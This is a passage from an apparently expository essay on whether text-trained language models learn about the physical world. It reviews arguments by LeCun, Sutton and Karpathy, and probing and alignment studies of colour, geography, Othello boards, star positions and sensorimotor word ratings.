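LeCun had already made a more philosophical case with Jacob Browning, a philosopher who worked in his department at New York University. Their essay *AI and the limits of language*, published in the magazine *Noema* in August 2022, describes language as one of several formats for information. It is good at expressing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at expressing irregular shapes, the motion of objects and the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures have the opposite weakness, since nobody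 can draw "either Picasso or Twombly".

Browning and LeCun also call language a low-bandwidth channel, because a sentence conveys little by itself. For example, the pen in "the box was in the pen" could be a writing tool or a playpen. People fill in the rest from what they know of the world. Browning and LeCun accept that a language model can fill in much of it from the surrounding text, and that learning to predict right answers gives it "some genuine understanding". But they compare this understanding to that of students who have picked up their professor's jargon, and they think further training on language would never deepen it enough.

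The essay gave two examples of the shallowness that readers could check. The models of the time could remember only about a paragraph, and they could explain long division but not do it. Neither is true of current models. The short memory was a limitation of those systems, so its disappearance is weak evidence about language. Long division matters more, because Browning and LeCun used it to show that learning to describe a skill is different from learning the skill. Models have since learned long division and many other skills that consist of manipulating symbols. Surfing is a safer example for Browning and LeCun, because no sequence of words amounts to surfing.

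### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is nearing the limit of what it can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. That data does not contain new theorems or technologies, so a system must produce its own data to find them, by acting and observing the results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step.

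Sutton went further in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He holds that a learner needs a goal, because without one there is no right or wrong thing to do and nothing to correct. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that leads to reward. The reward may come much later, so the learner also estimates how well things are going and learns from changes in the estimate. In a simplified form,

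surprise = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

A chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 0.5, take a rook, and raise the estimate to 0.7. It has not yet received any reward, but the increase of 0.2 makes it more likely to play such a move again. If the estimate had fallen, the program would have become less likely to do so.

Sutton thinks imitation gives a learner neither a goal nor surprises. During pre-training, the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next or anything else in the world. The model learns what a person said in some situation, but has no standard for judging whether it was the right thing to say. Sutton told Patel that the model can predict what people would say but not what will happen.

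Patel objected that next-token prediction already consists of guessing and adjusting to the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Patel is right about training, because the pre-training loss measures surprise. The training text also includes conversations, so a base model learns to predict how people reply to each other. But it doesn't learn from the results of its own actions, and after training, an unexpected reply doesn't change its parameters.

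Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematical problem often notice that an approach is wrong and start again. A model normally keeps such corrections only while the text is in its context, although developers increasingly let models keep notes. Sutton wants a system to store what it learns in the network itself and to keep learning for as long as it runs, because he thinks the world is too big to teach in advance. New employees become useful by learning about their own clients and colleagues, and no training set could have included all of that. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way, and he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

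The two men also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. According to Henrich, nobody could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

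The view that a learner needs experience of its own seems to underrate how much people learn from each other. Squirrels have plenty of experience of the world but have never developed chemistry. But a young hunter who copies an elder also goes out on the ice and sees whether the seal escapes, while a text-only model gets only the elder's account.

### Why they call human ratings prejudgement

Human feedback gives a model a reward, and so arguably the goal that pre-training lacks, but Silver and Sutton say this reward is not grounded in the world. Typically an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". In the notation used earlier for RLHF, the reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. A grounded reward would also depend on what happened when somebody followed the answer.

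One of Silver and Sutton's examples, a cake recipe, illustrates the difference. Suppose a model suggests boiling a whole lemon and putting it in the batter, including the peel. A rater who has never tried this expects the cake to be bitter and prefers an ordinary recipe. Training then makes the strange recipe less probable, however good the cake would have been, and more ratings of the same kind would lower its probability further. Silver and Sutton say that a model which depends on such judgements usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling", because it cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

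If someone bakes a cake and reports that it was delicious, Silver and Sutton count the report as grounded, even though it is a human opinion. They treat reports of pain or tiredness the same way. They distinguish between judging a proposal and judging its result. The same rating button could therefore collect either kind of reward, since a user might approve of advice about a stain just after reading it, which is prejudgment, or only after the stain has come out, which is grounded.

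Raters can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, just as most people can tell a good joke without being able to invent one. A model can therefore become better than its raters at producing answers, so "impenetrable" is too strong a word for the ceiling set by human judgement. Raters' judgements also draw on experience. A professional baker, for example, has seen how hundreds of recipes turned out. The ceiling is real when no rater can see in advance why something is good, as is often the case with a new drug or an unfamiliar move in Go.

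Silver and Sutton credit RLHF with driving rapid progress and producing systems that can handle an unprecedented range of tasks, but they complain that it made researchers neglect older parts of reinforcement learning, such as exploration and long-term prediction. They warn that a system without grounding in real-world data will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They suggest that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by forming hypotheses and running experiments.

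LeCun's astronomy example complicates this history. He notes that the apparent backward motion of some planets became easy to explain once people pictured the Earth as another planet going round the Sun. Such a change can come from rethinking existing observations, and a model trained on text has many of these. It would still need new observations to test its idea on unrecorded cases.

Silver and Sutton would keep people involved. They propose a reward function that chooses among measurable signals to suit what the user asks for. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the choice of signals. The system would learn mostly from the measurements, with human feedback setting its aim.

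### Pre-training as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied to Sutton within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He agrees that animals don't learn by being told the correct action. They may watch a demonstration, but nobody operates their muscles for them. But he doubts that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra is running after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and it could not have learned this by twitching at random and waiting for a reward. Evolution had already prepared its brain. Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution" because AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on a great many internet documents, which gives it a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

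Sutton had rejected a similar suggestion from Patel, that imitation might give a model useful prior knowledge. He said that nothing counts as prior knowledge unless there is some truth for it to be about. This is hard to accept when a later stage of training can test what the model learned by imitation. Human proofs gave AlphaProof a useful start because the program could go on to check proofs of its own. Sutton also cites AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had begun with them. He expects systems that rely on human knowledge to lose in the same way elsewhere. Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed to show what would happen in the real world.

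A few weeks later, Patel raised a better objection with Karpathy. He suggested that evolution gives an animal a way of finding knowledge more than the knowledge itself, because a genome is much too small to specify every connection in a brain. He put the human genome at three gigabytes, but it is only about 0.75 gigabytes (three billion letters at two bits each), which helps his case. Karpathy conceded part of this and replied that pre-training both fills a network with facts and produces general procedures for solving problems, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts, which he suspects make models rely too much on what they remember.

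The zebra shows that an individual can be competent before it has had much experience. It doesn't show that text can supply that competence, because evolution was itself a process of learning from consequences. Zebras that couldn't run soon after birth left fewer descendants. Pre-training instead rewards a network for matching what people wrote, whether or not acting on it would have helped anyone.

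### What each version predicts

If LeCun is right, text-only models should do well on facts that people put into words and on work with symbols, but badly on physical details that vary continuously. They might correctly predict that a lemon will roll, but not its path across an uneven table. The roboticist Martin Hebert, in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them. More text and larger models should help little with such details, while video should help a lot. If the volume of visual data is what matters, people blind from birth should also understand much less about the world than sighted people.

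Sutton and Silver's version, by contrast, predicts that a model trained only by imitation and on ratings given before the results are known will not get beyond what people already know or can recognise as good. Nor will it improve by learning from its own mistakes on the job. More ratings should not help where raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, but rewards based on actual results should raise the limit. Sutton alone makes the riskier prediction that systems that learn from experience throughout will eventually outperform those that begin with human text.

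Success in mathematics bears differently on the two versions of this view. LeCun already accepts that AI systems can succeed at mathematics, so their success is not evidence against his version. Silver and Sutton cite it as early evidence for learning from experience, but Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions. If a text-only model gained new abilities from running its own programs, that would support Silver and Sutton's version, but it would not show that the model could handle a mug. LeCun's version would be supported by a network that learned from video alone how mugs tip and fall, even if the network had never had a goal.

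## What the inside of text-trained models shows about colour, space and objects

A text-only model has never encountered a colour or a coastline, but researchers can record every number it computes as it processes the word "yellow" or "Oslo". They can therefore check whether training on text has given it internal states organised like the things people perceive. When they find such a state, the model may have inferred the structure from the way people write about the world, or it may have copied it from explicit descriptions, since the web is full of colour codes, map coordinates and star catalogues. The information comes from text either way. But if models need explicit descriptions, their success is little evidence about whether they can learn things nobody has described that way, such as how much a lemon's skin gives when pressed.

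### Reading a model's activity

The usual tool is a probe, a simple predictor that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe for latitude multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the activity for a city consisted of only two numbers, (2, 2) for Oslo and (1, 1.6) for Rome. Weights of 10 and 20 then give the right latitudes:

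Oslo: 10 × 2 + 20 × 2 = 60

Rome: 10 × 1 + 20 × 1.6 = 42

Two weights can fit almost any two cities, so this fit proves nothing until the probe also works for a city left out of the fitting. If the activity for Cairo is (1, 1), the probe predicts 30 degrees north, which is correct. In practice the activity consists of thousands of numbers, so a probe has thousands of weights and can easily memorise the items it was fitted to. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out items, and sometimes fit another probe to shuffled labels to see how much memorising alone can achieve.

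Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, as Williams requires, because the later layers may not use what the probe reads. Intervening on the activity, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick did with capital cities, can test this. Experimenters change the activity so that the probe reads a different value, let the model continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

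Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for when a network contains a world model. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read a simplified state of the world from the network's activity, for example a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. This is a weaker requirement than LeCun's, because the network need not predict the results of actions. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same state from the input, and as emergent only if that state is not already present in the output. It is causal if changing it changes the output as expected. Correct answers alone do not show that a system has a world model, since a program could predict positions in noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table.

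Their example of a causal world model comes from a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable reviews when the experimenters held that neuron at one, and unfavourable reviews when they held it at zero.

### Colours

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three early language models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colour. Its dimensions run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. The researchers matched words to places on the map using an earlier survey with 51 names for each of 330 colour samples.

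One test compared the similarities among 18 common colour words on the map with those inside the model, to see whether, for example, "violet" is close to "purple" and far from "olive" in both. The score is 1 if the two rankings of similarity agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. When the words were placed in simple matching sentences, the best layer of BERT, a model from Google, scored 0.24, which was statistically significant but far from a close match.

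The team also trained linear probes to predict each sample's position on the map. They scored a probe by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the colours. BERT scored 0.76, but a much simpler method, which only counted the words within one to three places of each colour term, scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that word counts contain a rough model of many things, including geography, so finding such a model inside a network does not show that the network did much to build it. Since simple counts scored so high, much of the structure of colour is apparently easy to find in text.

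Some details of the study suggest that ordinary usage contributed, though the study does not rule out copying from colour codes. Warm colours matched the map better than cool ones, whereas a table of codes lists all colours in the same way. Earlier research had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often red or yellow than blue. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the map less well, and words that describe many different things matched it better. However, appearing often in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, although such statements might seem the most direct source of information about colour. These patterns rest on only 18 words. Abdou and colleagues also did not intervene on the models, so the study cannot show whether the models used the structure.

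### Compasses and colours in rotated worlds

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, were particularly concerned about copying, and tested what models say rather than their internal activity. They gave GPT-3 small worlds written as text. One kind was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and if the 1 was in the top right corner, the answer was "northeast". Another paired colour names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. The prompt named some directions or shades, and the model had to name others. For example, it might see north and east and then have to identify south.

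GPT-3's training data probably included many colour tables, so Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds, in which they shifted every colour or direction by the same angle. The usual code for red now belonged to another colour, but red kept its relation to blue. A model that relied on memorised codes would fail. In scrambled worlds, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations too.

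| What the model had to name | Guessing within the category | Original world | Rotated world | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 16% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | Under 1% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in rotated worlds as in the original ones, so it was not just repeating memorised text. The much smaller GPT-2 models rarely did better than guessing on directions. The colour scoring was lenient, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The 11% score in scrambled worlds is therefore a fairer benchmark for colours than guessing.

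The rotation rules out memorised answers, but GPT-3 could still have learned from colour tables how RGB codes relate to each other and applied those relations to the rotated version. Copying is less likely for compass directions, because their layout can be worked out from having read that north is opposite south and that east is on the right when one faces north.

The results also suggest a practical answer to Newman's objection that relations alone do not determine which item is which. On a compass, examples of north and east are enough to determine the remaining directions. This resembles Harnad's idea that a learner can define most words once it has grounded a few. But the examples in this experiment were strings of characters, so GPT-3 had connected its words to a diagram in text, not to physical directions.

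### A board that no transcript describes

With a board game, researchers can rule out copying altogether. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C5 or D6, in 20 million games of random legal moves. It contained no mention of a board, and the model was never told that C4 is next to B4 or that discs change colour.

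The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the team trained another copy without games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

Small neural networks used as probes could identify the contents of the board's squares from the model's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the model was untrained. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes had been trained to tell black discs from white ones. The model's activity instead distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, so the same disc is classified differently after each turn. Linear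 probes trained on that distinction reached 99.6% accuracy.

Li and colleagues then altered the model's activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, which changes the set of legal moves. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included as errors. Without the intervention, the model made 2.68 errors on average, because it was still predicting moves for the original board. With the intervention, it made 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a vector to the activity, which left 0.10 errors. The model therefore uses its record of the board to predict moves.

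The model doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut can find them without the whole position. This fits Millière and Buckner's description of the model as a collection of local rules. But altering this internal board late in the game still changed the moves, so the model seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

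Since no Othello transcript describes the board, the model must have inferred it. This is the clearest evidence that predicting sequences can produce states organised like a world the model never observed. It is much weaker evidence of how far ordinary text allows this, because a complete list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, whereas everything ever written about lemons still omits much about them.

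### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are. They fed Meta's Llama 2 models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in position for places not used to train them. They explained 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for dates explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out.

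A probe could produce a map that isn't in the model. Suppose the model's activity recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where each country is from the coordinates in its training data, put every French town in the middle of France, and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. Their error score for a place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left out the country being tested. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model contains the geometry, and note that groupings larger or smaller than countries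 could explain the result. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.43, close to chance.

They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or date. In one test they gave the smallest Llama 2 model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and set one date neuron to a series of values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. Their evidence about places is less direct. When they switched off one neuron sensitive to location, the model became worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". This shows that the neuron matters for some geographical text, but they did not test whether changing a city's position on the model's internal map would change its answers.

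Copying could still explain the results, especially for dates, because people writing about an album usually say when it came out. Most of the places in the worldwide set have popular Wikipedia articles, which often give coordinates. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that showing the map was learned at all would take more work, because simple word counts contain so much geography. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed the same data with probes that can follow curves, and found curved structures for time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model. This describes the map's shape better but doesn't show where the map came from.

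### The night sky

The shape of a map can sometimes be a clue to its source. Star catalogues give each position as two numbers, right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. Right ascension runs from 0 to 360 degrees and then starts again, so two neighbouring stars may be listed at 359 and 1. A flat chart of these numbers would place them at opposite edges rather than side by side, as they would be on a sphere.

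In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Orion Nebula. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", none of which mentioned coordinates. They reduced the models' internal activity to its eight main patterns of variation, fitted a linear predictor to all but one of the objects and used it to predict the position of the one left out.

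In six of the seven models, the best predictions explained 65% to 85% of the variation, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would be 90 degrees out on average, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so a prediction often landed in or next to the right constellation. The models had arranged the stars roughly as they appear to someone looking up. The activity fitted a sphere, the flat chart's distinctive right-ascension coordinate added nothing, and the stars' actual distances from Earth had no consistent effect.

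This counts against the simplest form of copying, in which the activity reproduces the catalogue's numbers. But the models have clearly learned those numbers too. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other small objects within one degree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the one model of the seven whose activity showed little trace of the sphere, still did this for over 70% of objects. A model can therefore report positions accurately without using such a sphere.

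The sphere also depended on the question. It almost disappeared from the eight main patterns when the sentences were about who discovered an object or how bright it was. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suggest that questions about nearness may bring out how close names are in text, which would partly reflect how close the objects are in the sky. If so, the models built the sphere from many explicit statements like "Lyra is next to Cygnus", which would still be real inference. But without an intervention, it is unclear whether the models use the sphere for anything.

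### Whether language and vision models converge

Researchers can check how a model represents colours, places and stars against known coordinates. Most of what people see has no such coordinates, so some researchers instead compare language models with models trained only on images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, whatever kind of data they learned from. Images and text are both produced by the same world, and Huh and colleagues think that better models capture more of it. They also argue that the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them, so more general models have fewer ways to differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

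Their measure uses photographs with captions. The vision model processes the photographs, the language model processes the captions, and researchers list the k nearest neighbours of each item inside each model. The score is

alignment = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists ÷ k)

Suppose k is 10. In the vision model, the neighbours of a photograph of a lemon include a lime, a tennis ball and a canary. In the language model, the neighbours of its caption include the lime, a recipe and an orchard. If four of the ten neighbours match, the lemon scores 0.4. With 1,024 pairs, random lists would score about 0.01. The two models don't need to share a set of coordinates, because the measure compares only which things are close to each other.

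Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with vision models, and that better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. They acknowledge that some information may be present in one kind of data and not another. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model trained on touch could not match a vision model completely.

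*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found that the images people prefer for a caption align better with a language model's representation of that caption. But much of the work from 2026 questions how researchers measure convergence between vision and language models. Alignment scores can be above zero by chance, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which makes this more likely. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that this practice also hides where in the models the agreement arises. To account for chance, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the scores with those for randomly paired images and captions. Scores based on nearest neighbours stayed well above this baseline. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of representations were still above chance, but they no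 longer rose as models grew. This suggests that the two kinds of model agree on which things are close together but do not converge on the same overall arrangement.

Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend weakens when the comparison set grows beyond 1,024 items. This makes sense because the nearest neighbour of a lemon in a small set may be a lime, and matching it takes only a rough idea of fruit. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbours would be other lemons, and matching them could depend on details that captions seldom mention, such as the light, the angle or the bowl.

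Captions cause another problem, because two people describing the same photograph write different sentences, and a language model's representation reflects the sentence as well as the scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) proposes a correction that separates how similarly the models represent scenes from how sensitive they are to the wording of captions. Uncorrected scores may be too low as well as too high, since noisy captions can hide real similarity. The choice of method can also reverse a result. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), adjusting for chance turned a trend of 0.68 among Meta's LLaMA-1 models into one of −0.85.

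These measures show only correlation, as does a probe without an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested an intervention. For each word, it found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. It then used some of the words to fit a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto another's, and the rotation also worked approximately for the rest. When the experimenters rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's internal representation of one region of an image, the vision–language model reported a different object in that region and nowhere else.

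This is the strongest evidence that what a text-only model learns about objects has a usable counterpart in a model that processes images. However, a vision–language model also learns from text, which may partly explain why the two models agree. The comparisons with image classifiers partly avoid this problem, although people chose the categories those classifiers learn.

The agreement between text and vision also doesn't show what the language models learned. A model could place lemons near limes because it inferred how they look from scattered remarks, because its training text included descriptions of both, or just because that text identified both as citrus fruits. The model would have information about their appearance only in the first two cases.

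### Asking a text-only model to see

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, used the neighbour measure to test whether an instruction could bring out visual information. They gave captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, with an instruction to imagine seeing the scene, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or no such instruction. They had the model generate 128 tokens and averaged its activity over them. They compared the result with a vision model trained only on images and an audio model trained only on sounds.

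Asking the model to see brought its activity closer to the vision model's and further from the audio model's, and asking it to hear had the opposite effect. Both effects appeared only when the measurement included the model's continuation of the caption. When Wang and colleagues measured the activity for the caption alone, adding the instruction lowered the alignment.

One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction to see, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food. The instruction could also mislead the model. Given a caption about a map of Suess, a place on Mars, it wrote about Dr. Seuss instead, and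 the alignment for that item fell.

Wang and colleagues checked whether visual vocabulary alone caused the effect. Alignment fell when they rewrote the continuations without sensory words, but it also fell when they added ten random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction also slightly raised Qwen3's score, from 64.8% to 67.1%, when it answered questions about images from captions alone.

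Despite the paper's title, nothing in this experiment requires perception. The model writes a description of what a plate of fried rice looks like, and its activity then reflects that description. A person who had never seen the dish could do the same after reading a cookbook. The experiment shows that text-only models have recovered visual information that a bare caption does not bring out, and that earlier measurements probably underestimated it. In this case, the information seems more likely to have come from explicit descriptions, since food writers often say what a dish looks like. The experiment does not test whether the model could work out an appearance that nobody had described.

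### How a word becomes linked to a scene

Nearly all of these studies examine finished models. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, instead followed a link between words and their surroundings as it formed during training. They trained small models on transcripts of children and parents talking, with notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for notes and one for speech, so at the start of training the model had no information connecting the "book" in a note to the "book" in speech.

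The team measured the link by how much the right scene helped the model predict the spoken word:

gain = surprise at "book" with another object in the scene − surprise at "book" with a book in the scene

The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older type. At first, words that often appeared in both speech and notes improved most, so simple pairing explained part of the gain. Later, this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so the models were relying on more than how often the two codes had occurred together.

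Wu and colleagues traced the link to particular attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads copy information from one position in the input to another, and these heads copied it from the object in the scene to the point where the model was about to predict the word. Switching them off raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76.

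In this experiment, however, the scene was also text. The model learned that one set of symbols goes with another, which is relational grounding in the terms used earlier. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols become linked to each other. Copying colour codes or coordinates cannot explain the result, but the notes did name the object explicitly.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them, using an image encoder that had never learned from text. The gain was smaller but still grew with training. Heads that carried information from the part of the picture showing the object mattered again. Switching them off raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11. Here the link begins outside language, with a picture of the thing the word names. It still falls short of what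 Harnad asks for, because the model only has to mention a book and never has to do anything else with it.

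## How models' descriptions of sense and movement compare with people's

A model can arrange colour words roughly as people see the colours and still describe a lemon badly. To measure what people associate with a word, psychologists ask them questions such as how strongly they experience "lemon" by tasting, on a scale from 0 to 5. They average the answers and call a large collection of these averages a set of norms. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its ratings with the human ones.

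### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of people's word ratings, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. The study used seven of the features they rated, including how pleasant, exciting, large and concrete a word's meaning is, and how easy it is to imagine. None of the seven refers to a particular sense or part of the body. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words for six senses and for actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, such as hunger. The two sets share 4,442 words.

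The models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. When given the Lancaster instructions, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience each word through a sense or an action, which means the test measures only information about human experience.

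The simplest comparison was a rank correlation between a model's ratings and people's for each feature, where 1 again means complete agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, and 0.64 for excitement. Correlations were generally lower for the senses and parts of the body, though GPT-4 scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hands and arms. It scored 0.88 on separate norms about grasping, so it had more information about handling objects than its ratings of hands and arms suggest.

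Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. This is a lenient test, because a model's ratings probably resemble an average over many writers, and an average tends to agree with individuals better than they agree with each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on non-sensory features (four models on seven features), there was no sign that the model did worse than a person. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for senses and 2 of the 20 for parts of the body, and all six of these were GPT-4's.

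A third measure used each word's whole profile of ratings. If "lemon" scores 4 for taste and 3 for touch, and "vinegar" scores 4 and 0, the two words are 3 apart. The researchers calculated these distances from a person's ratings and from a model's, then correlated the two sets. The OpenAI models' correlations were only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. The Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower for both, and no lower for movement than for the senses. Overall, scores decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, but the stage at which they drop differs between models.

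Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement might be hardest for models. People seldom describe it. A recipe, for example, tells the cook to squeeze a lemon but not which muscles to tighten. Knowing about movement may also depend more on having a body. More detailed writing would help if missing descriptions are the problem, but the study cannot separate the two explanations.

### What comes to mind without a prompt

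A rating question names the feature the model should consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also studied what models write when the prompt doesn't name one. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The instructions included the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun", to illustrate the four categories the researchers used to sort answers: things people sense or do, social situations, internal states, and verbal associations.

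In the original experiment with people, 32.5% of the answers were internal states and 26% were verbal associations. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.5% and 45%. Claude Opus 4.6 was similar, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named internal states only 8% of the time. The models mentioned things people sense or do about as often as people did, but for different words. Across the four categories, the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, while the expected correlation between two separate panels of people is about 0.97. The models agreed with each other much more than with people.

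Another language model sorted the answers, but scores changed by only about 0.01 when two of the researchers sorted a sample themselves. The task in a second experiment was to give five clues that would help a partner guess a word. The best correlation for abstract words was again 0.37. Models seem to differ from people on both abstract and concrete words. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words, but the best score for concrete words was only 0.53, against 0.92 between panels of people.

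The same models did much better at rating words. The researchers gave them 751 nouns and asked how much they agreed with 14 statements about each, such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, close to the 0.87 expected between two panels of people. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models averaged 78% of the human limit when rating and 32% when listing.

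Models therefore have a lot of information about how words relate to feelings and senses that they don't use when they write freely. When the instructions asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 0.27 to 0.34, so misreading the task as a request for complete or correct answers seems to explain only part of the gap. Asking models to recall their own experiences lowered the scores of all three tested. Post-training may explain a little of the gap, since the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 and its tuned version 0.36 with the same prompt.

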